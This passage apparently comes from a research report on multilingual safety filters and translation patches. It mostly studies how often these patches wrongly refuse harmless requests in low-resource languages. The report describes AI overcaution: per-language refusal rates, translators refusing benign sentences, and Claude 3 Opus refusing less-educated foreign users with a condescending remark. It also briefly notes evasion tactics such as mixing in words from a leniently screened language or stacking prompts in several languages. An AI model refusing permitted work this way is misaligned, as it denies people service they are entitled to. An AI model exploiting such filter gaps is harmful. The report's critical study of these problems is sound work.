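CREST, a small filter from the company Repello AI, covers more low-resource languages than the other filters, but its results are the hardest to interpret. Bansal and Mishra (*CREST*, 2025) trained it on 13 languages, each representing a group of similar ones, and expected the training to carry over to the rest of the 100 languages it covers. In 11 languages absent from the training, including Hausa, Pashto, Sinhala, Javanese and Galician, the larger version's average F1 was between 82.6% and 86.3%, compared with 86.3% in English. Taken alone, these scores suggest that speakers of these languages get nearly the same service as English speakers.

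But three of the six test sets behind that average (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and RedTeam-2K) contain only harmful requests, so false alarms are impossible on them, and a filter that flagged everything written in Hausa would score 100%. The other three include harmless prompts. One of them, JailbreakBench, has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. The smaller version of CREST scored 70.37% on it in English, but three quite different filters could have produced that score.

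| Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged, of 100 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 5 | 70.37% |
| 76 | 40 | 70.37% |
| 95 | 75 | 70.37% |

In Hausa, the same version scored 66.38%. A filter that flagged all 200 requests would have scored 66.67%. We tried the possible combinations of flagged requests, and CREST could have scored 66.38% only by wrongly flagging more than half of the harmless ones. The rate of wrong flags in English could have been 5%, 40% or 75%, so we still can't say whether Hausa speakers fared worse than English speakers. Bansal and Mishra must have had the counts that would answer this, but they didn't publish them.

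They also note that machine translation limits their results, since they used it for both the training data and the non-English tests. On a set of culturally specific prompts not translated from English, the larger version's F1 dropped to 56.8%.

The published results for PolyGuard, a filter from the developers of PolyGuardPrompts, have much the same gap. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. In *PolyGuard*, they report that the best version reached an F1 of 87.1% on their own test, compared with 68.0% for Llama Guard 3. On eight other datasets, they report only the share of harmful samples caught. They give no false-alarm rate for any language, and they acknowledge that neither the data nor the filter covers low-resource languages.

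The labels in these tests are also uncertain. Kumar and colleagues had three people judge whether each text in a sample was harmful, and the judges' agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They disagreed about as often over the English originals as over the translations, so poor translation was not the main reason. Some of the false alarms counted in these tests will therefore be requests that a reasonable person might also have blocked. However, when HaloGuard's developers reviewed its errors on English tests, they judged that the filter had been wrong in 97% of the false alarms. Most of the mislabelled prompts they found were ones the filter had rightly let through.

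### A separate threshold for each language

If a filter gives each request a score, its developer could correct a simple bias by setting a different threshold for each language. For example, if the scores of all Thai requests, harmful and harmless, are too high by the same amount, raising the Thai threshold by that amount would give Thai the same error rates as English. HaloGuard has separate thresholds for different kinds of harm but applies the same ones to every language.

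To choose a threshold for Thai, the developer needs Thai requests that people have labelled harmless, to measure false alarms, and others labelled harmful, to measure misses. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. If a filter flags 5% of all harmless Thai requests, it could easily flag as few as one or as many as ten in the sample. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need to see about 300 harmless requests pass without a false alarm. Doing this for 46 languages takes almost 14,000 requests. Ideally, speakers of each language would write them, since a threshold set on translated prompts may be wrong for what people actually type.

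The service must also identify each message's language. People in India often mix Hindi and English in one sentence, but HaloGuard's translated training examples each contain a single language. An attacker could also exploit this mixing by adding a few words from the language with the most lenient threshold.

No threshold can separate harmful requests from harmless ones that the filter scores the same. HaloGuard's developers could lower the small version's false-alarm rate in Hindi from 68.5% to the English rate of 22.1% by raising the threshold. If the scores follow bell curves, the filter would then miss about 37% of harmful Hindi requests, up from 5.8%, which would restore the weakness that the patch was meant to fix.

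## Tests of input translation

The main argument for input translation is that a filter that works well in English and badly in Thai might do better if every prompt were first translated into English. Many models also answer questions better in English, so translation can improve the answer, which a filter can't do.

Input translation has two designs. In the first, the service translates a message into English only to screen it, and the model answers the original. In the second, the model answers the English version, and the service translates the reply into the user's language.

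English messages skip the translation in both designs, so service in English stays the same. The extra burden or benefit for speakers of another language, as measured by difference-in-differences, therefore equals the whole change in their service.

### One harmless question in both designs

In this invented example, a father asks in Yoruba how to kill the lice in his daughter's hair. The right advice includes leaving a lotion on for ten minutes. The table shows what three translation errors would do.

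| Invented translation error | Translation for screening only | Translation for answering |
|---|---|---|
| The translator drops "lice", so the father seems to ask how to kill his daughter | The filter blocks the question | The filter blocks it, or the model refuses |
| "Lice" becomes "fleas" | No damage, because the model reads the Yoruba | The father gets advice about treating a dog |
| In the reply, "ten minutes" becomes "ten hours" | Cannot happen, because nobody translates the reply for him | The father leaves the lotion on overnight |

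After the first error, the father at least knows that something went wrong. After the other two, which can happen in the second design, he gets fluent advice with no sign of a mistake. The first design avoids those two errors, although a model with poor Yoruba might confuse lice with fleas on its own. A service that also screens replies has to translate them too, which could cause another false alarm.

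The second design also changes how often the model refuses, because the model now reads English. Qwen 2.5 refused many everyday requests in Yoruba but almost none in English, so a good translator could remove nearly all those refusals. But Apertus 1.5 refused harmless prompts worded like harmful ones about ten times as often in English as in Yoruba, so translation could make these false refusals much more common. Im and colleagues relied on the same effect in the other direction when they routed English posts through Chinese.

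The second design is harder for attackers to exploit. If a bad translation makes an attack look harmless, the first design still passes the original to the model, which may understand it and comply. The second gives the model only the harmless-looking translation.

### Screening the translation

*X-Guard* (2025) describes a system of the first kind, which detects the language of a text, translates it into English and passes the translation to a filter. The system correctly labelled 70.4% of about 65,000 samples in 132 languages. If it was equally accurate on harmful and harmless texts, it wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless ones.

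*Translate, then Detect* (2025), from researchers at Meta, compares the detection of toxic or hateful online comments with and without translation, using labels from human annotators. For each language, the researchers compared the best combination of a translator and an English classifier with the best classifier that worked on the original text and had not been trained on comments from the same source. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages. The next table gives the AUC for 11 of them, ordered by the number of documents in FineWeb2, a public collection of web text.

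| Language | Documents (millions) | AUC on original text | AUC on translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 428 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | 89 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | 58 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 48 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | 36 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 21 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 14 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
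| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The bottom four languages count as wins for translation, but all their scores are below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The data sets for these four languages and for Hindi come from the same collection, so the fault may lie in the data. If the collection's labels were reversed, the four wins would be losses. Six languages scored below 0.5 both with and without translation. Translation won in nine of the other ten, of which Thai has the least text.

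Amharic, with only 0.28 million documents, had no comparable classifier and isn't among the 16. Translation reached an AUC of 0.99 for Amharic, compared with 0.88 for a classifier trained on Amharic comments from the same source. This is encouraging for a low-resource language, but odd, because the score is higher than in any other language, including Spanish and German, and the translator was a small version of Llama 3.1.

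To see what determined the benefit, the researchers tested different translators with the same English classifier and the same multilingual classifier. The advantage of translating grew with the amount of text in the language and the quality of the translation. They warn that translation could therefore widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. If it does, a company that uses translation for every language may greatly improve screening for Ukrainian speakers but do little for Kannada speakers.

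In one comparison, Llama 3.1 itself classified comments as toxic or non-toxic, and it was more accurate on translations than on the originals in six of the seven lower-resource languages. So translation can still help when the model would otherwise handle the original language poorly.

Speakers of the smallest languages may have no usable translator. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) scored Google Translate on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Google Translate scored 75.8 for Swahili, 31.5 for Twi and 21.1 for Yoruba, and did not support nine of the 31 African languages tested. In *Sunflower* (2025), a project on Ugandan languages, GPT-4o scored 33.1 when translating from Kinyarwanda, 12.4 from Acholi and 5.2 from Lugbara. A model trained for the region scored 19.4 from Lugbara, so some of this gap can be closed.

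Translating a text can change whether the same judge labels it harmful. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) compared harm labels for models' answers in lower-resource languages with labels for English translations of the same answers. The labels matched between 72.4% and 94.7% of the time. The answers were responses to harmful requests, and many were probably borderline, so translation should change verdicts on ordinary messages less often.

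*Translate, then Detect* supports translation as a way to rank comments by toxicity in languages with good translators. It does not report how many harmless comments each system would block at a given threshold, and abusive comments differ from dangerous requests, so we can't use its results to estimate how many harmless questions, such as those about lice, would get through.

### Translators that refuse

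A language model used as a translator may refuse to translate. In the Meta study, the standard version of Llama 3.1 refused to translate some of the toxic comments. If a filter receives an English refusal in place of a hateful comment, it will probably label the comment safe. A service could instead block every message that its translator refuses, but this would also block harmless messages that the translator refused by mistake.

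The researchers fine-tuned Llama on translation examples, which reduced refusals in every language. Annotators checked a sample of the comments that the original version seemed to have refused and found that the fine-tuned version had translated all of them. Detection improved in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text, but it could get worse in low-resource ones. Fine-tuning thus favoured well-resourced languages, as translation itself does.

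Harmless text can trigger these refusals too. *MultiSlav* (2025) tested two older models on sentences from a standard translation test. GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of them and Google's PaLM 2 for 0.12%, and all of these sentences were on subjects such as drugs, explosives or manslaughter. One sentence said that an apartment exploded when an official arrived, and one of the models translated it into Polish but blocked it in Czech. In the second design, such a refusal could keep a user from receiving a harmless reply that the main model had already written.

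### Ordinary questions, with and without translation

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, tested how the second design affects answers. They gave the model DeepSeek-V3.1 multiple-choice exam questions in ten languages, once in the original language and once translated into English. They also reported how often at least one of the two methods was right, so readers can calculate how many answers translation corrected and how many it made wrong.

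| All figures in % | Right when asked directly | Right after translation | Fixed by translation | Spoiled by translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4 | 86.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| German | 84.6 | 85.5 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Hindi | 83.1 | 84.4 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Bengali | 79.9 | 83.0 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Sinhala | 72.0 | 80.0 | 14.5 | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 71.7 | 79.2 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 61.6 | 33.8 | 11.2 |

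Translation helped most where the model was weakest. Out of 100 Yoruba questions, it corrected about 34 wrong answers and spoiled about 11 right ones, although some of these changes will be lucky or unlucky guesses. A company that used the second design as a safety patch could therefore give Yoruba speakers much better service. Under the first design, they would still get the direct answers, 39% of which were right.

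Accuracy in Korean, which the table leaves out, rose from 36.1% to 84.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little Korean, but the prompt was more likely the cause. In another of their tests, switching to a different Korean prompt raised accuracy from 36.7% to 77.6%. The same change raised Yoruba accuracy only from 45.2% to 46.4%, so the prompt does not seem to explain the Yoruba gap.

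Accuracy rose even on the tenth of the questions with the worst translations, from 53.2% to 67.3%. This seems to conflict with *Translate, then Detect*, where better translators brought larger gains, but the two tasks differ. Detecting toxicity can depend on one word, while an exam question can often still be answered after a rough translation. *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?* (2025) includes a mathematics problem translated from Thai that begins "Janet's egg lays 16 pounds of eggs a day". Janet eats three, uses four for her friends and sells the rest for two dollars each. Despite the garbled opening, a reader can still work out that she earns 18 dollars.

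The exam questions also favour translation because they were originally written in English, so translating them back roughly restores the original wording. A Yoruba speaker's own question has no English original to restore. The exam answers were also just letters, which didn't need to be translated back.

Translation helped little with harder mathematics. *PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 500 problems in each of 18 languages, all checked by native speakers. The languages included Catalan, Tatar, Chuvash and Germany's two Sorbian languages, which together have about 20,000 speakers. The models were given the problems as written, with instructions to reason in English, and after translation into a better-resourced language. Neither the instructions nor the translation improved results substantially. The translation model was small, and one wrong symbol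 can ruin an olympiad problem, so a better translator might help more.

Translating the reply is probably the weaker step in the second design. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared models on seven tasks in 14 African languages and found that translating into those languages from English or French was especially difficult. But a model that answers directly must also write in the language, and may do that no better. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found that most of the eight models it tested wrote less fluently when prompted in Igbo than in English. A fair test would have Igbo speakers compare finished replies from both routes, which the multiple-choice studies do not do.

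### Questions about local culture

Translation is riskier when a question concerns the speaker's own culture. *CulturALL* (2026) tested models on questions about everyday situations in 14 languages, and accuracy on English translations was 36.4%, 8.08% lower than on the originals. *CARE* (2025) likewise found that models generally answered cultural questions better in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese than in English, especially in Chinese. All three are widely spoken languages with plenty of text.

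*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) compared about 80 models in 13 languages to test whether this also holds for smaller languages. The researchers asked general questions and questions about local culture, each in the local language and in English, and estimated the models' ability on a scale that corrects for difficulty. The table converts their averages into percentages that show how often a model would correctly answer a question in the local language if it gets that question right half of the time in English.

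| Languages | General question | Question about local culture |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | 23% | 43% |
| Bengali, Greek | 28% | 44% |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | 32% | 48% |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | 37% | 55% |

In every group, asking in the local language worsened answers far less on cultural questions than on general ones. But in most languages, English still gave slightly better answers to cultural questions, because the models' weaker command of the local language outweighed the benefit of using it. The exceptions were mainly languages with plenty of text, such as Chinese and French, and the strongest commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered most cultural questions better in the local language. As models improve, the second design may therefore start to do users more harm than good. The test used only translations that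 native speakers had approved, so everyday machine translation would do worse.

For some languages, translating prompts into English may lose little local knowledge. In the Igbo study, six of the eight models showed no significant difference in cultural knowledge between English and Igbo prompts, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores more than doubled in Igbo. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found that nearly all of 26 models reflected local values less accurately when prompted in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English, though the drop was small and may come from the models' weaker skills in those languages.

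*PerCul* (2025) examined what went wrong when researchers translated Persian stories about cultural customs into English. In about 27% of cases, English had no equivalent for something in the story, such as when several Persian terms all became "sugar bowl". In another 19%, the translation was correct but lost a nuance. In the remaining 54%, the translation was accurate but the model still answered wrongly. Some other stories became easier in English because the translator added a few explanatory words.

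### Four objections

Lucas and colleagues argue in a position paper that translation can't serve as a general safeguard. They object that it can destroy the cultural context needed to judge harm, leaves filters assessing an artificial kind of English, adds cost and delay, and makes English the standard for judging what people say in other languages. They cite PolyGuard in support of the approach they criticise, but PolyGuard is a filter trained on translated data and checks users' messages in the original language.

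The objection about context is plausible, and the sugar bowls show how a translator can lose a distinction. But most of the evidence concerns the context needed to answer a question, not to judge whether it is dangerous. *Translate, then Detect* provides the best comparison for judging harm. For seven languages, it includes classifiers trained on comments from the same source as the test data, and these matched or beat translation in four. A filter with good local training data may therefore catch things that translation loses, but few low-resource languages have such data.

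Translating a request into English can also supply missing context. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang and colleagues list requests that seemed to lose their meaning even when translated perfectly from English. One, in Bengali, was for a named person's US Social Security number. An English filter would recognise that as a request for private data, but it would be less likely to recognise a Bengali insult that has no English counterpart.

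None of the classifiers in the Meta study had been trained on translated text, yet translating the input still gave better results in German, Turkish and Ukrainian. The unnatural English that machine translation produces evidently doesn't make screening useless for those languages, but it could matter more for Yoruba, where the translations are less natural.

The cost depends on the language. Models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and companies usually charge by the token. *The African Language Tax* (2026) counted how many tokens the same text needs in different languages. With a tokenizer that OpenAI uses, Swahili needs 1.54 times as many as English, Zulu 2.26 times and Amharic 7.37 times. So people who write in Amharic already face high costs even without translation.

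The second design adds an English copy of the message and an English copy of the reply. One model writes each copy and another reads it, so the service processes each English token twice. If a language needs k times as many tokens as English, and all tokens cost the same, then

extra processing as a share of a direct exchange = 2 ÷ k.

The relative increase in cost is 130% for Swahili, 89% for Zulu and 27% for Amharic, and it is smallest for the languages that were already the most expensive. A cheap translation model would reduce the increase further, and the first design costs less because it translates only the message.

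There is less evidence on delay. *BabelSafe* (2026) timed several versions of Llama Guard without translation, and they took between 0.05 and 0.28 seconds per text. Translation takes longer because a translator must write out the whole text, while a filter can return a short label. The first design can shorten the wait by screening the message while the model starts its answer. The second must translate the message before the model can start, and then translate the reply. On a slow connection, the added delay could annoy users more than an occasional false alarm.

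The objection to judging requests in English is partly about who should decide what counts as harmful, which error rates can't settle. It also raises the practical question of whether a service needs English at all. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested filters that approve or block the actions of AI agents. The researchers translated only the user's request. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 blocked harmless actions at a rate 5.0 percentage points higher when the request was in Amharic than when it was in English. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in English and all five other languages, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, so the test doesn't show how well it reads Amharic. The researchers suggest translation as a possible remedy for filters that block too much, but they did not test it.

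## Evidence from deployed services and their users

Companies seldom announce that they have patched a chatbot for a particular language, and outsiders cannot rerun the earlier version to compare. Outsiders learn about live services from filter documentation, the safety figures that developers publish with new models, and users. Language-triggered refusal should be the easiest patch for them to notice, since it affects every message in the language.

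### How a service identifies a language

A service that treats languages differently must first guess which one each message is in. The usual tool is a small program that has learned how often words or short strings of letters occur in each language. It picks the language in which the message would be most likely. For two candidate languages, and treating words as independent, the calculation is

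odds after reading = odds before reading × (ratio for word 1) × (ratio for word 2) × …

where each ratio is how many times more common the word is in the first language than in the second.

Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, shares much vocabulary with Hindi. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service gets 1,000 Hindi messages for every one in Maithili, and that each word of a typical Maithili message is twice as common in Maithili as in Hindi. The odds favour Maithili only after ten words, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so a language-identification program using these odds would label an eight-word question about a child's fever as Hindi. For a language unrelated to Hindi, each word might be ten times as common in that language as in Hindi, and four words would be enough.

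A program that ignores how common each language is makes the opposite mistake. If it labels 1% of Hindi messages as Maithili, about ten Hindi messages will be mislabelled for every real Maithili one. Refusing messages labelled Maithili would then mostly affect Hindi speakers.

Some messages have no single correct language label. "Hospital" is the same word in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan. Many people also mix two languages in a sentence or type Hindi in Latin letters, and a single label is then wrong for part of the message or misleading about all of it. The system in *X-Guard* handles one such case by detecting prompts that stack questions in several languages, a known form of attack, and translating the questions one at a time.

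### What a service does with the label

A service can let messages in an unsupported language through without screening, rather than refusing or rerouting them. This leaves harmless answers unaffected but gives users less protection. If the service mistakes one language for another, users get the treatment the company chose for the other language.

There seems to be no documented case of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini refusing a request because of its language. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that Claude typically replies in the user's language, with quality that varies by language. A rule to refuse requests in Zulu, for example, would be hard to keep secret, because any Zulu speaker could discover it by asking for something harmless, such as a recipe. A rule that sent Zulu messages to a weaker model instead of refusing them would be much harder to notice.

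This kind of rerouting exists, but the known trigger is the topic. Claude Fable 5 falls back to another model when its filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology are triggered. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. It adds that users are notified when a filter is triggered, but that the filters seem quite sensitive. This average could hide a serious problem in a language that few sessions use. If one session in a thousand were in Yoruba and the filters wrongly diverted half of those, the overall fallback rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points.

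Filter developers sometimes publish lists of supported languages. Meta's list for Llama Guard 3 has eight: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. It omits Bengali, Catalan and all African languages, so a service that restricted every unlisted language would harm their speakers. The list does not itself block any language, because the filter will label text in any language and each company that installs it decides how to handle the unlisted ones.

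Being on the list doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either. In *X-Guard*'s tests, the larger version of Llama Guard 3 labelled 92.4% of texts correctly in English, 87.2% in French, 75.0% in Thai and 72.8% in Hindi. On 100 stacked prompts in Nepali, Maithili, Persian, Arabic and Vietnamese, none of which is listed, it was right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. These figures combine false alarms with missed harm, so they don't show whether Hindi speakers were blocked more often or protected less.

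A claim about a filter's multilingual performance may also rest on a task other than classifying content. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a report on an open filter, gives multilingual results for exam questions in 14 languages. OpenAI notes that this test does not directly assess how well the filter classifies content. Neuwinger and colleagues used a filter of this type to judge replies in 60 languages, which is another reason to treat their figures for the smallest languages with caution.

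### Refusals by language in system cards

Developers describe how they tested most new models in a document called a system card or model card. Two of Anthropic's cards from 2026 report refusals of harmless requests by language. Anthropic used prompts that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, such as a question about how unconscious bias forms and how researchers measure it. The first four rows of the table come from the card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the last two from the one for Claude Mythos Preview.

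| Harmless requests refused (%) | English | French | Russian | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.35 | 1.49 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
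| Mythos Preview | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Opus 4.6 refused about 11 in 1,000 of these requests in Arabic and Hindi and about 4 in 1,000 in English. Anthropic gives no margins of error for single languages. If all seven languages had equal numbers of prompts, the overall margin implies roughly ±2 in 1,000 for each, so the gap is probably real. Anthropic says the model seems to strike a slightly different balance in some languages. Ning and colleagues had already found that a much older Claude model was oversensitive in Arabic.

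Refusal rates changed a good deal between versions, and in both directions. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, refusals rose by 0.15 percentage points in English and fell by 0.43 in Hindi, a difference-in-differences of −0.58 points in Hindi speakers' favor. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, refusals rose by 0.21 points in English and 0.70 in Hindi. The extra increase for Hindi speakers was 0.49 points, or about five more refusals per thousand sensitive questions.

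The Sonnet comparison uses two slightly different sets of prompts. This probably matters little for the refusals, because Opus 4.6 was tested on both sets and scored nearly the same on each (1.06% and 1.11% in Hindi). Over the same interval, Sonnet's unsafe answers to harmful Hindi requests fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. A stricter threshold in Hindi would produce both fewer unsafe answers and more false refusals. But a new model differs from the old one in many ways, and Anthropic doesn't attribute the change to any work on Hindi.

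Mythos Preview nearly eliminated both the refusals and the gap. It also answered somewhat more harmful requests than Opus 4.6, mainly about illegal drugs, so its low refusal rate may only partly reflect better judgement. Still, its safety on harmful requests was about the same in all seven languages. A model can evidently treat Hindi and English alike on this test without becoming much less safe in Hindi. But only a limited set of partners could use Mythos Preview, so these figures do not describe a public chatbot.

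None of the seven languages is low-resource, but some of their speakers belong to linguistic minorities, such as Arabic speakers in France or Russian speakers in Estonia. The figures are directly relevant to these speakers, at least if they write the standard language. The cards contain no figures for speakers of Yoruba, Khmer or Quechua.

The test may also be too easy to reveal a difference. Anthropic built a harder one in which harmless questions come with long justifications or an academic setting. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.09% of the ordinary set and 8.5% of the harder one. In one example, a medical student preparing a hospital presentation asked for common symptoms of chemical exposure, and Sonnet 4.5 declined because the detailed background looked like an attempt to seem legitimate. Opus 4.6 answered that question and refused 0.04% of the harder set. Anthropic ran this test only in English,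 so a model could be overcautious about such questions in Hindi and the table would not show it.

### What the newer cards leave out

In the corresponding sections of later cards, Anthropic pools the results for the seven languages. It reports that Opus 4.8 refused 0.36% of harmless requests through the programming interface and 0.49% on claude.ai, the company's public chatbot, while Fable 5 refused 0.01% and 0.49%.

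The difference between those two settings shows the effect of a patch on a real product. On claude.ai, Anthropic adds a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the user's message. Anthropic reports that with the prompt, Fable 5.1's rate of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%. The prompt has other purposes too, but Anthropic attributes the increase in safe responses to the prompt's safety instructions.

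This comes close to the before-and-after comparison needed to answer the question, but Anthropic doesn't report results for each language. If each language had the same number of prompts, an overall rate of 0.34% could come from 0.34% in all seven, or from 2.4% in one and none in the other six. Anthropic must have the separate figures, since it ran the prompts in each language.

The tests behind the card's refusal rates also cover only the model and the system prompt, whereas a Hindi speaker on claude.ai faces the live service's filters too. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters will still block some harmless uses, although they raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

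OpenAI and Google publish their results in other forms. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to refuse harmless ones, but this claim is about requests in general. The GPT-5.5 system card lists safety scores by type of content. One low score, for hateful material, came from requests to translate such material, which OpenAI's policies allow. If OpenAI had trained the model to raise that score, the card would have shown an improvement even though people who depend on translation had lost a legitimate service.

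Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports changes from the previous model instead of rates, and gives a single safety score across languages it doesn't name. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card has the same format. From Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash, violations in the multilingual safety test fell by 5.45 points, while unjustified refusals rose by 0.25 points. The card doesn't show whether the extra refusals occurred in the languages where safety improved, or even whether the refusal test included any language besides English.

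### English questions from people described as foreign

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on 1,817 multiple-choice questions in English about science and common misconceptions. The models received a short biography of the supposed user before each question. The biographies varied in the user's education, country and command of English. As a control, the models also received every question without a biography.

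All three models were less accurate on the questions about misconceptions when the biography described a non-native speaker or someone with little education. Claude 3 Opus also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% in the control. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused no more often than in their controls. In one refusal, Claude wrote that the question "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that it refused to answer less educated users from Iran and Russia on subjects including nuclear power, anatomy and women's health, but answered the same questions for other users.

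The experiment varied the description of the user but asked every question in English, so it provides no evidence about how Claude treated questions in Persian or Russian. The biographies were mostly machine-written, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that they were close to caricature. Real users seldom introduce themselves this way, although assistants that remember earlier conversations may collect similar details.

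The experiment also does not identify a safety patch as the cause. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings taught Claude to avoid misinforming people who seemed unlikely to understand, but they had no version without that training to compare it with.

All three models are long out of date, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on 2026 models. A repeat would be useful because people whose questions are refused in their own language, such as Yoruba, may try again in imperfect English. If the model then reacts to signs that the writer is foreign, the second attempt could go badly too.

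### What users of social media report

There are more first-hand reports from users about social media than about chatbots. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a US nonprofit, spent 18 months studying how platforms moderate posts in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It describes all four languages as low-resource and concludes that users experienced moderation differently and inconsistently.

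The first of its case studies, Elswah's (2024) *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, covers a group of North African dialects spoken by an estimated 100 million people, according to the Internet Society's *Content Moderation in the Global South*. Thakur's summary of the findings in *New CDT research report* says that many users believed platforms were censoring political content. They turned to "algospeak", altered spellings or substitute words that automatic moderation fails to recognise. They also organised mass reports because the official channels for reporting posts worked badly. The study attributes part of moderation's inaccuracy to a lack of training data in the dialects and a lack of diversity among the people who build the systems.

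In *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. They too found that the systems struggle with these languages, and they attribute this to systemic causes as well as scarce data.

Some of this should also apply to assistants, because a filter on a chatbot's input does much the same job as a filter on posts and lacks the same data. A Moroccan who writes in dialect may learn very little from seeing "Arabic" on a list of supported languages or at the head of a column in a system card. Users can also learn to work around the filter by rewording a question or switching to French, but this takes effort even when it works.

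Other parts of the moderation research apply less well to assistants. Platforms control what strangers may read, often under pressure from governments, whereas an assistant's refusal affects one person's private conversation. Chatbot users also have no equivalent of mass reporting. Users' belief that a platform censors political posts is evidence of distrust, but they can't see why a post lost its audience and may be wrong about the cause. The research also doesn't compare moderation before and after a change, so it can't show that a stricter filter made matters worse.

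### Why complaints and logs miss people who leave

A company could look for the damage in its own records. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* describes a study in which Anthropic compared conversations by language for another purpose. It covered more than 300,000 anonymised conversations from two weeks in May 2026, in the 20 languages most used on claude.ai. The Decoder reports that Claude was warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and that it questioned users' assumptions and corrected details more in English and Russian. A company could count refusals in the same way, but the 20 most used languages exclude most of the languages that attackers favour.

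Another weakness of conversation records is that people who give up stop appearing in them. Suppose that 1,000 people each ask a chatbot one harmless question a week in a low-resource language. Of these, 900 ask about everyday matters, and the chatbot refuses 1% of their questions. The other 100 ask about medicines, and it refuses 40% of theirs. Half of the people who get a refusal never return.

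| Invented example | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asking about everyday matters | 900 | 882 | 860 |
| People asking about medicines | 100 | 41 | 13 |
| Share of all questions refused | 4.9% | 2.7% | 1.6% |

The refusal rate falls by two thirds because 87 of the 100 people with questions about medicines have stopped using the chatbot, which has not changed. Anyone watching only that rate would conclude that the patch caused problems at first and then worked better. The total number of users has dropped by only 13%, which a company could easily attribute to fading novelty.

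Complaint records have similar gaps. To complain, people must realise that the refusal was a mistake, find the complaint form, write in a language the staff can read, and expect somebody to act. A person who has only used the chatbot in Zulu may not know that it answers the same question in English. Someone who switches to English after a refusal still counts as an active user, and their later conversations will look like satisfactory service in English. People who never try the chatbot because a relative told them it is useless in Zulu leave no record.

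Samples of real traffic have these problems too, and they also contain few conversations in minority languages. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often disallowed content appears in traffic that resembles real use. Such a sample represents each language in proportion to its use. If one conversation in 10,000 is in Zulu, a sample of 100,000 contains about ten Zulu conversations, too few to measure even a 20% refusal rate reliably.

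Sending the same harmless requests to the full service before and after each update avoids the problem of departing users. To learn how many people leave, a company would have to follow everyone who first wrote in Zulu in a given week, including those who later switch to English or stop using the service. It could then compare them with people who first wrote in English that week, since some users leave any service for reasons unrelated to refusals.

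## The arguments for and against accepting the cost

Some patches prevent harmless users from getting useful answers, and some do this more to speakers of low-resource languages than to English speakers. Whether a company should still install such a patch depends partly on values. But both sides also rely on factual claims, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to most of them.

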